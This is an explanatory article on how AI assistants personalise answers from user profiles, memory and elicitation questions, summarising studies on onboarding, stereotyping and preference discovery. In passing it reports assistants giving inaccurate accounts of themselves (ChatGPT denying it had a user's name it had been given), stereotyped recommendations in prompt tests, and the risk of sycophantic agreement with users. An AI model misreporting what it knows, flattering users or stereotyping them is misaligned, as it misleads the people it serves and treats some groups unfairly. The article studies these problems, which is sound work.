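# Personalising AI assistants from minimal user information

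## How an AI assistant learns about its user

Personalising an AI assistant means adapting its answers to the person asking. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which generate text in response to a request. A model given only the request will produce much the same answer for everyone. This is often harmless, as when someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol. But many requests have no single best answer, so a company that builds an assistant has to decide how much to find out about its users, and when.

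*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail, precise clinical language and evidence-based treatment protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical training who wants plain instructions to act on. An answer written for the therapist would be close to useless to the patient, who couldn't tell which protocol applies to them, and one written for the patient would teach the therapist nothing new. An assistant could write for both, with simple advice at the top and the clinical material underneath. That would be better than picking one reader at random, but each of them would still have to find their own half, and the therapist's half would have to be shorter to keep the patient reading.

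Both answers could be medically correct. They differ in preference alignment, a score for how well an answer matches what a given user wants, as distinct from whether it is correct. Bose and colleagues write a user's preferences as a set of pairs, where each pair joins a criterion (level of detail, say, or use of analogies) to the value the user wants on it. The score depends on the answer and on that set together, so one and the same answer can score high for the therapist and low for the patient. A task may have dozens of criteria on which people could differ, but any one person cares about few of them. In the tests that Bose and colleagues ran, with 20 to 30 criteria per task, the simulated users cared about two to four on average. (The researchers had first removed the commonest criteria, so the number in ordinary use may well be higher.)

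The easiest approach is to ask a new user nothing and assume they have the average preferences of all users. This can serve unusual users badly. Suppose ten people ask about back pain, nine patients and one therapist, and that on a scale of technicality from 0 to 10 the patients want a 1 and the therapist wants a 9. The average is 1.8. An assistant that aims for the average misses each patient's preference by 0.8, which they will hardly notice, but misses the therapist's by 7.2.

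Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, put the alternative into a formula. An ordinary language model picks each word according to

p(next word | words so far),

the probability of that word given the text before it. A personalised model uses

p(next word | words so far, user).

The formula is tidy, but it leaves open what "user" stands for in practice and how the information got there.

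### From the user to the prompt

Most current products add some text about the user to the prompt that contains the user's request. Princess Sampson and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, catalogue the ways this text reaches the prompt in *It's (Getting) Personal* (2025). They also stress that users know about some of these ways and not about others.

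The simplest way for an assistant to learn about its users is for them to write the information themselves. They can include it in the request, as when somebody looking for a restaurant mentions the neighbourhood they live in. The therapist could likewise begin by stating their profession. Users can also write a self-description, a short text about who they are and how they want to be answered, which the product attaches to later requests. In ChatGPT this feature is called custom instructions, and Google labels its field "Instructions for Gemini" (9to5Google, 2026). Account settings such as age, language and location also provide information about the user, though it is cruder.

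If the user has written nothing, the assistant can ask them what they want, which is called elicitation. Asking "Do you have any medical training?" would distinguish the therapist from the patient in one turn. That question would be irrelevant to most other requests, so elicitation takes more than a fixed questionnaire.

The assistant can also infer things that nobody stated. Someone who types "lumbar radiculopathy" instead of "back pain" probably has clinical training, although they may only have copied the phrase from a scan report. Inference can also draw on data outside the request. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* explains that if users connect their photo library to Gemini, Google uses the pictures to infer their interests, their relationships to the people shown and the places they have been, partly by matching the user's face with locations and timestamps. Sampson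 and Bogen describe a more opaque form of inference, in which separate AI models summarise a user's behaviour, compare it with that of other users and compress the result into a long string of numbers. It can then be hard for anyone, including the developer, to tell which traits went into it.

Lastly, users can import information from elsewhere. They can connect an email account or a calendar, or bring their history over from a rival assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes how the user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes a summary of the user's preferences for the user to paste into Gemini. Users can also upload their whole chat history as a file. Importing is a way to avoid the cold start, in which an assistant has no history with a user, or none relevant to the present task.

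Self-descriptions, account settings and imported summaries persist across conversations. What users mention in a chat lasts only for that chat unless the product saves it. Within a chat, the product resends the earlier messages, or a digest of them, with every new one, but the next conversation starts without them. Memory features save facts from past conversations and reuse them in later ones, and companies have built them in several ways. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, describes the first version (April 2024) as a list of notes that the system wrote mostly in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process that reads across past chats and automatically selects what to keep, and in 2026 it rebuilt memory around that process. Claude, by contrast, saves individual topics during the conversation. Anthropic's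 *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that users can read and edit.

All of these stores are user profiles. A user profile is any stored record about a user that the model receives along with a request, whether the user or the system wrote it. Examples include a two-line self-description and a digest of two years of chats.

A large profile holds more than any one request needs, so the product has to select entries. A common method is retrieval, in which software compares the meaning of the request with that of each stored entry and takes the closest matches. For the back-pain question, it ought to pick out "works as a physical therapist" and pass over "has two cats". "Was training for a marathon" is harder to judge, because it could matter a good deal to a patient with a sore back or could be three years out of date. A profile is noisy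 if it contains entries that are wrong, outdated, overgeneralised or irrelevant to the request, and selection is the last chance to keep those entries from reaching the model.

The assistant then adds the chosen entries to the prompt alongside the request, and the model uses the full prompt to write its answer. The model itself does not change. A company can instead retrain part of a model on a customer's data, but Sampson and Bogen treat a version for a single person as conceivable rather than common, and note that companies mostly retrain models for whole fields or groups of users.

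### What the main assistants offer in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all now have a memory, a place for users to describe themselves and a way to connect other accounts, but the companies differ in what they turn on by default. Anthropic turns memory on by default for Claude's Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but Claude does not store health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google also turns on Gemini's memory of past chats by default, but users must opt in before Gemini can draw on their Gmail, Photos or YouTube history, according to Google's help pages. In November 2026 Google offered a similar opt-in for its search engine, inviting users to connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely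 yours*). ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, depending on plan and region. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* gives no default for personal accounts, but BGR, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that memory was on everywhere except the European Union.

So a user who changes no settings will usually acquire a profile simply by chatting. Starting small and staying small takes a decision.

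### A few lines or a full profile

The debate over whether personalisation is a good thing began before the products existed. Kirk and colleagues wrote in May 2024, just as ChatGPT was getting a memory feature, when the academic literature on personalised language models was still small. They objected that developers had tuned models for hundreds of millions of people on feedback from, typically, fewer than a hundred, and had given everybody the same defaults. They compare such a model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits well enough if you have an average build, and a personalised model to a bespoke one. Personalisation had also become technically easy, because the newest models could take in prompts long enough to hold an entire user profile.

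To identify the likely effects of personalised assistants, Kirk and colleagues looked to older technologies: personalised search, which had helped people find things faster, and social media and recommender systems, which had raised worries about compulsive use and a narrow range of news. A personalised assistant needs fewer prompts to give a useful answer, but users may come to depend on it. It can respect a user's values but also feed their biases, especially if it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or reflects their views too much. It gives people more control over the technology while collecting more data about them and sorting them into types. Kirk and colleagues don't rank these benefits and risks by likelihood or severity, so their list is best read as a summary of the arguments. Their most useful observation is that the benefits and risks increase together, since people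 are most likely to over-rely on an assistant that serves them particularly well. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) likewise describes changes that could increase both people's reliance on ChatGPT and its access to their lives.

One option for a designer is a brief start, in which the assistant takes a few lines about the user, or none, and learns the rest as they talk. This asks little of the user at the outset, which matters because telling a system about oneself takes work, and Kirk and colleagues worry that it amounts to unpaid labour for the provider. A brief start also means that the company holds less data. Sampson and Bogen point out that almost every method of personalisation beyond the current conversation requires someone to store and analyse data about the user, and that a person who mentions an illness to get advice about symptoms may not want it to shape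 advertisements or answers on other subjects. Data minimisation, the principle that personal data should be limited to what a stated purpose requires, also favours a brief start, and in some places it is a legal duty. Users can prune a profile afterwards with tools such as Gemini's new memory summary, which Ellis (2026) explains in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, but this also takes work.

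A short profile also contains less information that can become outdated. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. It gives the example of a user who once asked for dinner in Singapore, went home to California, asked for take-out and got a list of places open at five in the morning in Singapore.

The first argument for a full profile is that it spares users the tedium of explaining themselves again and again. OpenAI gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a long checklist, and the photographer has to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it starts from the camera, housing and flashes they already own and names a compatible part. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the feature, so it shows what memory can do but not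 how often it works this well. Still, anyone with a long-running project will recognise the benefit. Anthropic also argues for continuity, with the example of a user who mentions once that a deadline has moved and finds that the next conversation starts from the new date.

Some users are far from the average, like the therapist who missed out by 7.2. Kirk and colleagues expect personalisation to help speakers of less common dialects, people writing in a second language and people with disabilities, whom the defaults serve badly. However, these same people may have to do the most work to get an assistant to fit them. A profile built automatically from past chats would spare them that work, but Kirk and colleagues also think that profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a system learns people's traits implicitly.

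A user who is far from the average may not need a full profile, though. The therapist needs the assistant to know one fact, which they could state in five words. A fuller profile makes it more likely that the assistant already has the right fact when the user doesn't think to mention it, and users mostly don't. How much more likely depends on how closely the new request resembles the old ones. Bose and colleagues stress that preferences change with the task, so that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, and that a cold start can therefore happen even with a user who has a long history. If the therapist has spent two years asking about spines and shoulders and then asks for help with a child's algebra homework, that history doesn't show whether they want a hint or a worked solution.

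## Short self-descriptions and the effort of writing them

A physical therapist who asks an assistant about back pain would get a better answer if they mentioned their profession, but they may not think to do so. Someone who opens an assistant for the first time usually has a task in mind, such as writing a letter to a landlord, and questions about who they are delay that task. They also can't foresee what they will ask in three months, so they can't tell which facts about themselves will matter. The therapist might fill in a form with their city, their age and a preference for a friendly tone, and never mention their job.

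### What a sign-up form costs

Designers call this first stretch of use onboarding, and the usual advice is to ask for very little during it. Microsoft tells designers of AI products to question new users only when other ways of dealing with the cold start have failed. Designers who do ask should keep the session short and, if possible, optional, collect the minimum that makes a meaningful difference, and let people carry on without finishing. Microsoft warns that the process is "cumbersome and distracts from the user's goals", and that people may not see what they get in return for their information. Its examples are favourite films and cuisines, which people can pick from a list, but it is harder to list the ways someone might want tax law explained.

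Most of the relevant measurements come from websites and recommender systems. The cleanest test is from *Personalized first day*, a project of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In November 2018, the foundation's Growth team began showing people who had just created an account on the Czech or Korean Wikipedia a short survey about why they had joined and what interested them. Wikimedia expected the questions to be "potentially disruptive" to anyone who had signed up in the middle of an edit. For a month, the team gave the survey to some newcomers but not to a control group, and found no significant difference in how many went on to edit. The team was not yet using the answers, so the test isolated the effect of the form itself, which was too small to detect. A long form might well do more damage, and these newcomers had already shown some tolerance for forms by creating an account.

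People will answer quite a lot of easy questions if paid. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* tested a system that identifies an item by asking questions about it, in a 2020 user study of 489 conversations with 21 crowd workers. The workers answered an average of 15 questions per item, and 71.4% said they would be willing to answer between 10 and 20. The median answer took five seconds, so answering took about a minute in a typical session. Workers gave the right answer 95% of the time, but there is no right answer to a preference question such as "How much detail do you like?", and a person's honest answer often depends on the situation.

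Answering a questionnaire can be worth the modest effort. *Eliciting New Wikipedia Users' Interests via Automatically Mined Questionnaires* (2019) asked people who had recently joined Wikipedia to compare articles chosen from their answers with articles chosen in other ways. They preferred the questionnaire's recommendations to the most viewed articles by 182 to 108, with 70 ties, and to the most edited articles by 211 to 55. But they preferred collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have worked on, to the questionnaire by 172 to 115. A few answers therefore produced better recommendations than treating everyone alike, but worse ones than a record of what people had done.

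There appears to be no published figure for the share of people who abandon an AI assistant's set-up questions, change its default settings or fill in custom instructions. OpenAI could presumably count the last group, since *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compares users who have custom instructions with users who don't. *Offscript* (2025), which audits whether models follow such instructions, remarks that researchers have paid less attention to how people use the feature than to which prompts work. The closest evidence on defaults is a spring 2025 survey of ChatGPT users, reported by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues in *Personalization Double Binds*. It found that 68% did not know ChatGPT had a memory, which makes them unlikely to have adjusted it. Even among users whose memory already had entries, 55% did not know about it.

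### Wanting a profile without writing one

People seem keener for an assistant to have information about them than to provide it themselves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed regular users of deep-research tools, which search for sources and write up a report. All but one valued a tool that had more information about them, and they thought the best sources for this were papers they had written or read and their project documents. Fewer than half wanted to answer follow-up questions.

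*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) found a similar reluctance to write among people asked about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. While 78.9% wanted influence over these prompts, the most popular way to have it was setting preferences without writing a prompt from scratch (20.2%), followed by picking from ready-made options (14.7%) and letting the prompt adapt automatically (13.8%). One participant said, "I don't always know what to type for a system prompt."

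For *From Prompting to Partnering*, Thu and Kocaballi (2025) interviewed eight everyday ChatGPT users just after each had asked it questions from inside and outside their own field. The participants disliked having to restate their goals in every new conversation, and they strongly supported a stored profile with details such as profession, skill level, dietary restrictions and learning goals. They also complained that ChatGPT sometimes assumed knowledge they lacked and at other times gave explanations that were too basic.

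Thu and Kocaballi then built a mock-up of ChatGPT with five new features, and six of the eight participants returned to try it by composing an email. One feature was a panel for adjusting tone and length, and another was a set of reflective questions to help users work out what to ask for. One participant liked the questions because they reduced the load on the user, while another worried that there would be too many. The study was small and seven of the eight participants used GPT-3.5, so it is useful mainly as a list of what users wanted. ChatGPT has since added memory, which was the main thing they wanted.

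Even people who are willing to describe themselves may do it badly. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write an instruction telling a chatbot which kinds of question to personalise. The most common theme, from 22%, was not to personalise work questions, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Other instructions gave a model almost no guidance, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". The same people had also marked which of 20 concrete questions they wanted personalised, and their general rules did not always match their choices. A self-description is a general rule of this kind, and it can be wrong even when it is sincere because people write it before seeing the cases it will apply to.

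### What a long intake buys

A company could respond with a thorough intake, hoping that the answers justify it. The most direct test of this is an experiment by Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025), in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*. They recruited online workers in the United States with experience in marketing, design or product work, and analysed results from 331 of them. Everyone first took tests of personality, mood, abstract reasoning, emotional intelligence, attitude to learning and creativity. A chatbot then interviewed them about their marketing experience and working style, asking, for example, how they would approach a sceptical audience. GPT-4o condensed the test results into about 200 words and the interview into another 200 to 250.

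Participants wrote a marketing campaign of 300 to 400 words for a fictional lab-grown-meat company, with help from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 116 people to a generic assistant, 114 to an assistant given their own profile, and 101 to an assistant given another participant's profile, which the paper calls partial personalisation. A language model that was not told which group each person was in scored the campaigns from 1 to 10. On a sample of 100 campaigns, its scores correlated well (r = 0.72) with those of 200 human professionals.

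People whose assistant had their own profile wrote campaigns that scored 0.59 points higher than those from the generic group (standard error 0.21). That is a fair amount on this scale because the scores were close together, with the middle third of campaigns scoring 7 and the top third 8. When Kelley and colleagues had seven other models do the scoring, the gain fell to about 0.35 points. Participants also rated the personalised assistant as more helpful, by 0.46 on a five-point scale, and needed 2.3 fewer messages.

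The experiment does not establish, however, that a person's own profile works better than a stranger's. About 90% of participants assigned a stranger's profile thought the assistant was tailored to them, the same as among those with their own profile, and they saved just as many messages. In an analysis of quality that lets the effect vary with marketing skill, the estimated gain for somebody with no marketing skills is 2.4 points from their own profile and 1.4 from a stranger's, each with a standard error of 1.1. Only the first is statistically significant, and the paper treats the second as no difference, but the gap between the two estimates is 1.0, less than the standard error of either.

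Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the assistant any marketing person's profile. The personalised assistants produced more finished material and asked fewer questions, and a stranger's profile could plausibly have much the same effect. The strangers in this study were also fairly similar to each other, since they all worked in related fields. A patient's profile would presumably have worked much worse for the therapist.

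Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found less benefit from a comparable effort. Their intake survey covered demographics, psychological scales, life events and hobbies. It took participants a median of 26 minutes, paid at $20 an hour. Over the next five days, 992 people had daily conversations about personal relationships with a chatbot that had a summary of their survey, a summary of their earlier conversations or no personal information (the control group). The survey group noticed the tailoring but did not find the chatbot more competent or useful, or feel closer to it, than the control group did. Ratings of competence, usefulness and closeness rose in every group over the five days.

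After the first conversation, the survey group was less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The memory group was also less inclined to take it, even though its chatbot had nothing to remember yet and had received only the instructions on how to personalise. Akbulut and colleagues note that those instructions may explain the difference. An assistant can put people off if it is told to act as though it knows them, regardless of how much it does know.

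The studies' different measures can't fully explain their different results, because Kelley's participants gave their assistant better ratings as well as producing better work. A more likely reason is that Kelley's interview was more relevant to the task. It was about marketing and came just before a marketing task, whereas a general survey of someone's hobbies and temperament may be of little use when they want to repair a friendship. Neither study included a group who wrote just two lines about themselves, which is the comparison that matters most here. A description such as "I design packaging and have never run a campaign" might have achieved most of what the tests and the interview did. Both studies also paid their participants, so we can't infer from them how many people would complete such an intake unpaid.

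### How a model fills the gaps

Two lines can do much to personalise an answer because the model fills in details they leave out, based on what it has learned about similar people. A language model learns which words tend to occur together in its training text. If "physical therapist" is in the prompt, anatomical terms and references to treatment protocols become more likely in the answer, because they are common in text by and about physical therapists. In Kirk and colleagues' formula, those two words replace "user". They also make the answer more likely to reflect other things the model associates with the profession, such as a certain income, working day or taste in shoes, if the request touches on those.

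How good are these guesses? Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, measured them on choices that real people had made in surveys and, in one case, on real journeys. Their method turns a model's guess about a person into a prior, a statement of what that person's preferences probably are before anyone has seen them choose. It assumes that people weigh the features of each option. For a journey,

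utility = β(cost) × cost + β(time) × time + ...

where the β's are the person's weights, and the probability of choosing option A is

exp(utility of A) / sum of exp(utility) over all the options.

Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model for trade-offs rather than for the β's directly, because the β's have no natural units. In one example, the model reads that a traveller is a woman aged 39 to 54 with an income between 50,000 and 100,000 Swiss francs, who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. It then estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour.

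Suppose the answer is 30. A train that is an hour faster than another but costs 20 francs more is then worth 10 francs more to her overall. The method converts francs to utility by dividing by the standard deviation of the prices in the survey. If that is 40 francs, the faster train's utility is 10/40 = 0.25 higher, and the formula gives a 56% chance that she takes it. The method then puts a bell curve around each weight to allow for error, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each choice she actually makes.

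The width of that bell curve is the same for everyone. The researchers had tried having the model estimate its own uncertainty, but it was far too confident about people described in only a few lines, and they had to widen its stated ranges about sixteenfold before the method learned as quickly from real choices.

The evaluation used seven sets of choices, with 100 people held out from each. The table gives the percentage of choices the method predicted correctly before it had data on any of that person's choices. An uninformed prior contains no information about which features people like.

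| Choice | Uninformed prior | Model knows the task only | Model also knows about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 |
| New cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 |

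With details about the user, the model's guess beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points. The top of that range slightly overstates the gain, because the uninformed prior did worse than random picks on both travel datasets. Measured against random picks, the gains on those datasets are still large, at roughly 28 and 37 points.

Most of the improvement came from information about the task. Given only that someone is choosing a car, a model can already predict that they would prefer a lower price. Details about the user raised accuracy most for trips in London, where they included whether the person had a driving licence and a car in the household, and for beer, where they included the person's usual type and the price they typically paid. They also raised accuracy for Swiss intercity travel, by about seven points. On the remaining four datasets (two on new cars, one on electric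 cars and one on credit cards), these details lowered accuracy by one to four points. With 100 people, differences that small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that age, income and education helped the model predict which car someone would choose.

Arcanjo and colleagues also express the value of a guess as the number of other users a company would have to survey to predict equally well. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, the guess was worth about 6 to 40 surveyed users. Measured by accuracy, it was worth at most about 6, except for beer, where it was worth about 65. The guess is therefore useful for a new product with no customers. An established product has far more than 40 customers, and a model fitted to everyone else's choices, without any personal details, predicted better than the guess on six of the seven datasets.

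On three datasets, including the London trips, one observed choice by the user was also enough to erase the guess's lead in accuracy over the uninformed prior. A preference between two trains is much simpler than a preference for how an essay is written, and the language models in these tests were small, so the strongest current ones may guess better. But the results suggest that a guess based on a brief description should be easy to overturn.

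### Stereotypes from names, race and gender

A guess from group membership can also be a stereotype. Wang and colleagues show this by repeating two methods from earlier research. One puts a name in the prompt that Americans strongly associate with a race and gender, such as Emily Miller or Darnell Pierre. The other asks the model to keep in mind that the user is, for example, Black. With the second method, GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every woman who wanted a film for the evening and to no men. It recommended *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of the men and none of the women, and *Black Panther* to all the Black users and 6% of the white ones. Gemini made much the same recommendations to each group.

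These users were imaginary, so Wang and colleagues also ran a field study with 800 real ones. Half used ChatGPT and half used Gemini, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In April and May 2025, the participants switched on personalisation in their own accounts, pasted 13 standard questions into separate new chats, and sent back the answers. The researchers then compared how often each group received each recommendation with how often they would expect it to if the group labels were shuffled at random.

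Most of the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, which few people would object to. Gemini also recommended credit cards with slightly lower annual fees and neighbourhoods with slightly lower incomes to women than to men. American law restricts sex discrimination in credit and housing advertising, so even these slight differences deserve a closer look. The film recommendations no longer showed their earlier pattern, and ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of its 400 users, 200 of whom were Black.

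If anything, the answers were too uniform. When people asked ChatGPT for five cuisines to cook, its list included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of 387 people, and Ethiopian for four. The inferences that the chatbots seemed to make were often poor. ChatGPT suggested Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom identified as queer men.

Both sets of results can be right, because they describe different situations. In the prompt tests, the model receives one fact about the user right beside the question and, in the second method, an instruction to bear it in mind. In a real account, the same fact may be missing or stored among dozens of others unrelated to race or gender. The chatbots may also have made little use of the information they had. ChatGPT denied having the user's name in 39% of the cases where the user had supplied one. The field study shows that ordinary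 accounts in spring 2025 produced little stereotyping, and that researchers who rely on imaginary users can badly overestimate it. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, so the same study might find more personalisation today, both welcome and unwelcome.

A short self-description resembles the prompt tests more closely than a typical account does. Someone who writes only "Black woman, 34, Atlanta" has given the model her race, gender, age and city but nothing about her taste in films, and those four facts will accompany every request for a film. A longer profile that mentioned the last ten films she enjoyed would leave less to guess. This favours fuller profiles, but it is inferred from the contrast between the two sets of results and still needs a direct test.

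She could also leave out race and gender, but that has a drawback too. In a separate survey of 1,200 people, Wang and colleagues asked which questions a chatbot should personalise, and on what basis. Black participants wanted answers that took account of their race for 16.7% of the questions, against 11.1% for white participants. Women wanted answers that took account of their gender for 23.0%, against 19.9% for men. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same groups were also more worried about stereotyped answers (6.4 for Black participants against 3.6 for white participants, and 5.6 for women against 3.6 for men). They were more worried about generic answers too (6.2 for Black participants against 4.8 for white participants, and 5.7 for women against 5.3 for men).

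Wang and colleagues describe a double bind. A Black user who mentions their race risks direct discrimination, where the assistant treats them differently because of it. If they don't mention it, they risk indirect discrimination, because they get answers written for a default user who is probably white, and those answers may serve them less well. The groups differed by only a few percentage points in what they wanted, and most people in every group did not want race or gender taken into account for most questions. The groups differed more in how worried they were, but this doesn't show in their settings, because all the groups were about equally willing to switch personalisation on.

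Users can partly avoid this problem by describing a preference without naming the group. "Suggest West African dishes as well as Italian ones" gives the model no reason to infer anything else, and "use clinical terms" would do the same for the therapist. But such instructions cover only the requests the user thought of, while "I'm a physical therapist" also helps with others because the model can infer what the user might want.

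## Asking new users a few questions

An assistant can ask questions to learn what it needs to know for the current request, including facts the user left out of a self-description. But it has to think of the right questions. Each person cares about only a few of the many possible criteria, so most questions will be about something that doesn't matter to that user.

### How well models ask

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this without help. They took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests of knowledge and reasoning, in subjects from competition mathematics to medicine and social situations. They paired each problem with ten of 100 invented people, which made 10,000 cases. Language models wrote a personality and a background for each person and then, for each of that person's problems, a short list of preferences weighted by importance.

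Another language model played the user, answering whatever the assistant asked but volunteering nothing. Each assistant went through three conditions. In the baseline condition, it saw only the problem. In the discovery condition, it was told to find out the user's preferences before answering and had up to five turns to do so. In the oracle condition, it received the full list of preferences at the start.

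A language model scored the final answer on each of the user's preferences, and the weights combined these scores into one number:

preference alignment = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + ...

Some models write better generic answers than others, so Li and colleagues also placed each discovery score on a scale between that model's other two results:

normalised alignment = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline).

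Suppose a model scores 3.0 at baseline and 4.0 with the full list. If it scores 3.3 after asking questions, its normalised alignment is 30. If it scores 2.8, the result is −20, and its users would have been better off with the generic answer.

Li and colleagues tested 21 models, the newest from the generation of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Out of 210 combinations of model and task, 61 (29%) had a negative score. Six of those scores were less than one point below zero. Each score is an average over 1,000 cases, so the 29% is a share of combinations, not users. The share of attempts that made alignment worse could be higher or lower. For example, a combination with a positive average can still include many users who got a worse answer than before. Both Li and colleagues and Bose and colleagues sometimes describe the 29% as the share of attempts that made alignment worse.

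The failures were concentrated in certain models and tasks. Asking questions first made o3-mini worse on nine of the ten tasks, while five models, including o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, improved on all ten. Eleven of the 21 models got worse on a test of logic, and ten got worse on one of the two mathematics tests. The best result was 40.3, from Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, so no model closed even half the gap to the oracle on any task.

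Learning more about a user can make a model's answer fit them less well. Li and colleagues think the models over-corrected, changing parts of the answer that had been fine. The models also learned little about each user, because they asked on average only about 1.5 of the five questions they were allowed. If a model asks only about analogies, it may rewrite the whole explanation around that one reply, even though the user also cares about length and tone.

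Models that asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.445). This correlation doesn't show that a given model would improve by asking more, so Li and colleagues also made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions. Alignment rose with the number of questions on common-sense and social reasoning but fell on mathematics and science, so telling a model to ask more doesn't help on every kind of task.

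Personalisation also made the answers less accurate. Models got 65.2% of the problems right at baseline, 61.8% when they had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Two thirds of the loss therefore came from following preferences rather than from having to ask about them. Accuracy fell most in competition mathematics, by 12.1%, but rose by 5.4% on common-sense questions. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on mathematics problems gives models a narrow set of solution methods, and that a preference such as avoiding calculus forces them to use methods they are worse at.

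### Newer models

The models in *PrefDisco* are now more than a year old. Tests of their successors measure slightly different things but point to a similar weakness. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user's earlier preference comes into doubt, as when someone who liked savoury food mentions that they have been exploring local bakeries. Human annotators first read 500 dialogues and picked the reply they preferred. When the preference was settled, 90.4% of their choices were replies that acted on it, compared with 8.5% when it was in doubt. In the doubtful cases, they more often chose replies that asked an open question (27.0%), checked whether the old preference still held (28.4%) or offered options (26.6%).

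Dey and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. When a preference was in doubt, the models took one of the three popular approaches only 36.9% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 did best, at 62%, and the four small open models trailed the four commercial ones by about 17 points. But when the models had to choose among four ready-made replies, they picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time, and when told which approach to take, they carried it out on 95% of turns. Without such guidance, they tended to go ahead and answer. Giving them definitions, examples or time to reason did not reliably help, although training them on the human choices helped somewhat.

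*ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether a model notices what a user has left unsaid, gives a similar diagnosis. On one of its three kinds of test, none of 16 models passed more than 37% of the time. Scores there did not track the models' results in reasoning and coding, and the paper attributes the failures to default behaviour rather than a limit on ability. More thinking time does not seem to change the default either. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. It apparently spent the extra effort improving its answer rather than checking whether it had understood the request.

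When newer models do ask questions, they often ask unnecessary ones. In a shopping task in *Beyond expert users* (2026), a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to end the conversation too early, and no model recovered more than 54% of what the user wanted. None of the models explained technical features without being asked, but some users need an explanation before they can answer a question. For example, someone buying their first tent can't say what waterproof rating they want until they know what the ratings mean.

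### Learning from other people's answers

A model that asks questions unaided has to guess what matters and interpret each answer in isolation. Bose and colleagues, including several of the *PrefDisco* researchers, presented a method called CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. CAPE adds data on which preferences tend to go together in other people. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other.

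CAPE does most of its learning before the new user arrives, by building a belief model from other people's complete profiles. The model represents how likely each preference is and how the preferences correlate. CAPE treats the new user's preferences as a hidden state, which the assistant can't observe directly but can learn about from answers. After each answer, it updates its beliefs and chooses the next question. At the end, it predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the prediction to a language model that writes the response.

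The version that is easiest to follow by hand assumes that users come in a few types. Bayes' rule gives the update after each answer:

P(type | all answers) ∝ P(latest answer | type) × P(type | earlier answers).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the probabilities until they add up to 1. The prediction for a preference that the assistant hasn't asked about is an average over the types:

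P(preference) = sum over types of P(preference | type) × P(type | answers).

Suppose the people who ask about back pain are of two types, specialists and laypeople, and that the odds are even. The assistant asks, "Do you want to see the evidence for each treatment?" Of the specialists, 80% would say yes, and of the laypeople, 20%. If the user says yes, the probability that they are a specialist becomes

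(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Suppose also that 90% of specialists and 10% of laypeople want anatomical terms. The chance that this user wants them has risen from 50% to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, although the assistant never asked about terminology.

To choose between questions, the assistant can calculate how much each one would reduce its uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

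H = −(sum over types of p × log₂ p).

With two types, entropy is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the type is certain. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

information gain = H(now) − sum over answers of P(answer) × H(after that answer).

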